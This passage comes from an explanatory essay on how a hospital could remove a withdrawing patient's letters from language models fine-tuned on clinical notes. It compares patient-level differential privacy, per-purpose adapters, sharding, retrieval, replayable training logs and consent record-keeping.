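With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this comes to about 0.13. These are worst-case limits, and the real effect may be much smaller. But the people with the most notes, who are often the sickest, have the weakest protection.

The hospital should therefore apply the protection to each patient as a whole. The software would combine the gradients from all of a patient's notes and limit the total, so that ten notes could move the weights no further than one note could. The model would learn less from long histories, and the hospital would have to know which notes belong to the same person. The limit would still not cover information about the woman in the sister's letter.

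Szep and colleagues measured how much differential privacy reduced performance on records from their Munich hospital, with $\varepsilon = 6$. For follow-up plans based on discharge summaries, the score for similarity to the doctors' own plans fell from 0.715 to 0.699 with a model of 1 billion weights, and from 0.739 to 0.715 with one of 8 billion. The smaller model had scored 0.523 before fine-tuning, so private fine-tuning achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy (F1) in extracting facts from pathology reports fell much further, from 0.862 to 0.551. There were only about a tenth as many of those reports as summaries, which probably made the noise harder to average out.

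Their privacy results are harder to interpret. In the test that supplied the first letter of each name, differential privacy cut the smaller model's average from 46 correct names to 27. That is close to the 25 it produced before fine-tuning, so many of the 27 may have been guesses. For the larger model, the counts were 83 before fine-tuning, 48 after ordinary fine-tuning and 50 after fine-tuning with differential privacy, so this test provides little evidence about whether the method helped.

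The formal guarantee was also weak. A limit of $\varepsilon = 6$ allows the probability of a given training result to change by a factor of about 400 when one sample is added or removed. The limit applied to each sample rather than to all of a patient's records, because the data did not show which documents belonged to the same patient.

### Why limited influence is not the same as refusal

Bourtoule and colleagues explain that differential privacy can't replace removal, because any $\varepsilon$ above zero allows each record some influence. If both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were zero, the probability of training producing any particular model would be the same whatever the letters said, so the model could learn nothing from them.

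The best reply is that a patient's influence on a model should not matter if it is small enough. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) defines approximate unlearning by almost the same inequality as differential privacy, comparing the unlearned model with one trained without the removed records. By that definition, a hospital that trained with a patient-level limit of $\varepsilon = 1$ has "unlearned" any one patient to that degree before she asks, without changing any weights.

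That argument has some merit when one patient withdraws and cares only about exposure, but it fails when many withdraw, because the limits add up. If 400 patients withdrew in a year, the combined limit would be $\varepsilon = 400$, and the hospital could no longer claim that their letters had made little difference. The argument also fails for a patient who objects to how the model is used, because a model trained with differential privacy could still screen applicants for an insurer, using what it learned from all the patients together. The hospital should therefore leave out the letters of people who have refused, and use differential privacy to protect those who agreed.

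### Consent and training records

All these designs depend on the hospital knowing where each letter went. For each letter, it needs to record the patient's code, the version of the consent form and the dates when consent was valid. It also needs to record which letters and base model each training run used, and the resulting adapter or shard. A model registry should then list every copy in use, including compressed versions and any model trained on another model's outputs. When the woman withdraws, the hospital can look up her code to find which adapters to retrain and which wards or vendors need the replacement.

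Porter and colleagues ask for versioned datasets, so that the hospital can reconstruct what it used for each model. If the hospital saved a full copy of the letters for every version, the woman's letter would remain in all the old ones. Saving each version as a list of codes that refer to a single store of letters avoids this. Deleting her letter from the store removes its text from every version but leaves its code as evidence that the hospital once used it.

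*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) goes further and logs enough to repeat the training exactly. For every small batch, the software records the examples used, their order, the random seed, the step size and the position in the run. It also saves the weights periodically. To remove an example, it returns to a version saved before that example first appeared and repeats the training from there, leaving the example's place empty. In a test that removed a random 5% of the examples from a model with 2.8 billion weights, every weight matched a separate reference run.

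The log would need only 32 bytes per batch, or about 40 kilobytes for the hospital's 1,250 batches, plus the list of examples. It would also help an auditor, because a replay on the same equipment and software should match the original run exactly, so there would be no small differences that could hide a forged batch.

But the developer must set up the log before training, and the method often saves little computation. If $k$ withdrawn letters are scattered at random through a single training pass, the first appears on average $1/(k+1)$ of the way through. The hospital would have to replay the run from that point, which on average means about half the run for one withdrawal and about 90% for nine.

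The records need their own protection, because a list of patients whose data trained an HIV clinic's model reveals their diagnosis even if the model does not. The hospital should store codes instead of names, keep the key that matches codes to names separately, and let very few people see both the records and the key.

### Choosing a design for the hospital

| Design | After the woman withdraws | Limits on purpose | Main weakness |
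|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | Retrain it on the other 39,999 letters | Same purposes for every letter | Deleting it removes everyone's contribution |
| One adapter per purpose | Retrain each adapter that used her letter | Yes, while the hospital controls the files | Staff can misstate their purpose |
| 20 shards | Retrain about 5% of the system | None | Slow drafts, and little saving on large batches |
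| FlexOlmo-style module | Retrain the hospital's module | Only for a whole dataset | Too coarse for one patient |
| Retrieval system | Delete her letter and its index entry | Yes, letter by letter | Copies in logs and drafts |
| Differential privacy | Nothing changes | None | Her influence remains |

Porter and colleagues suggest sharding for systems that expect frequent or large removals, but it would save almost no computing for the hospital's drafting tool. If 400 patients withdrew each year and the hospital retrained every three months, each batch of 100 would require retraining nearly all 20 shards. Handling the 400 one at a time would take as much computing as 20 full runs a year, compared with four on the quarterly schedule. Sharding makes more sense for a developer whose full training run takes weeks and who must respond to each request quickly.

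The best choice for this hospital is probably one adapter per purpose, retrained every quarter from the original base model, with a retrieval system for facts about the patient being treated. If an adapter will leave the hospital's servers, the hospital should add patient-level differential privacy and accept some loss of quality. Only the diabetes research adapter would then be trained on the woman's letter. If she withdrew and tests showed that the adapter could reproduce her letter, the hospital could switch the adapter off the same afternoon. Researchers would have to use the base model until a new adapter was ready, but ward doctors could keep drafting letters as before.
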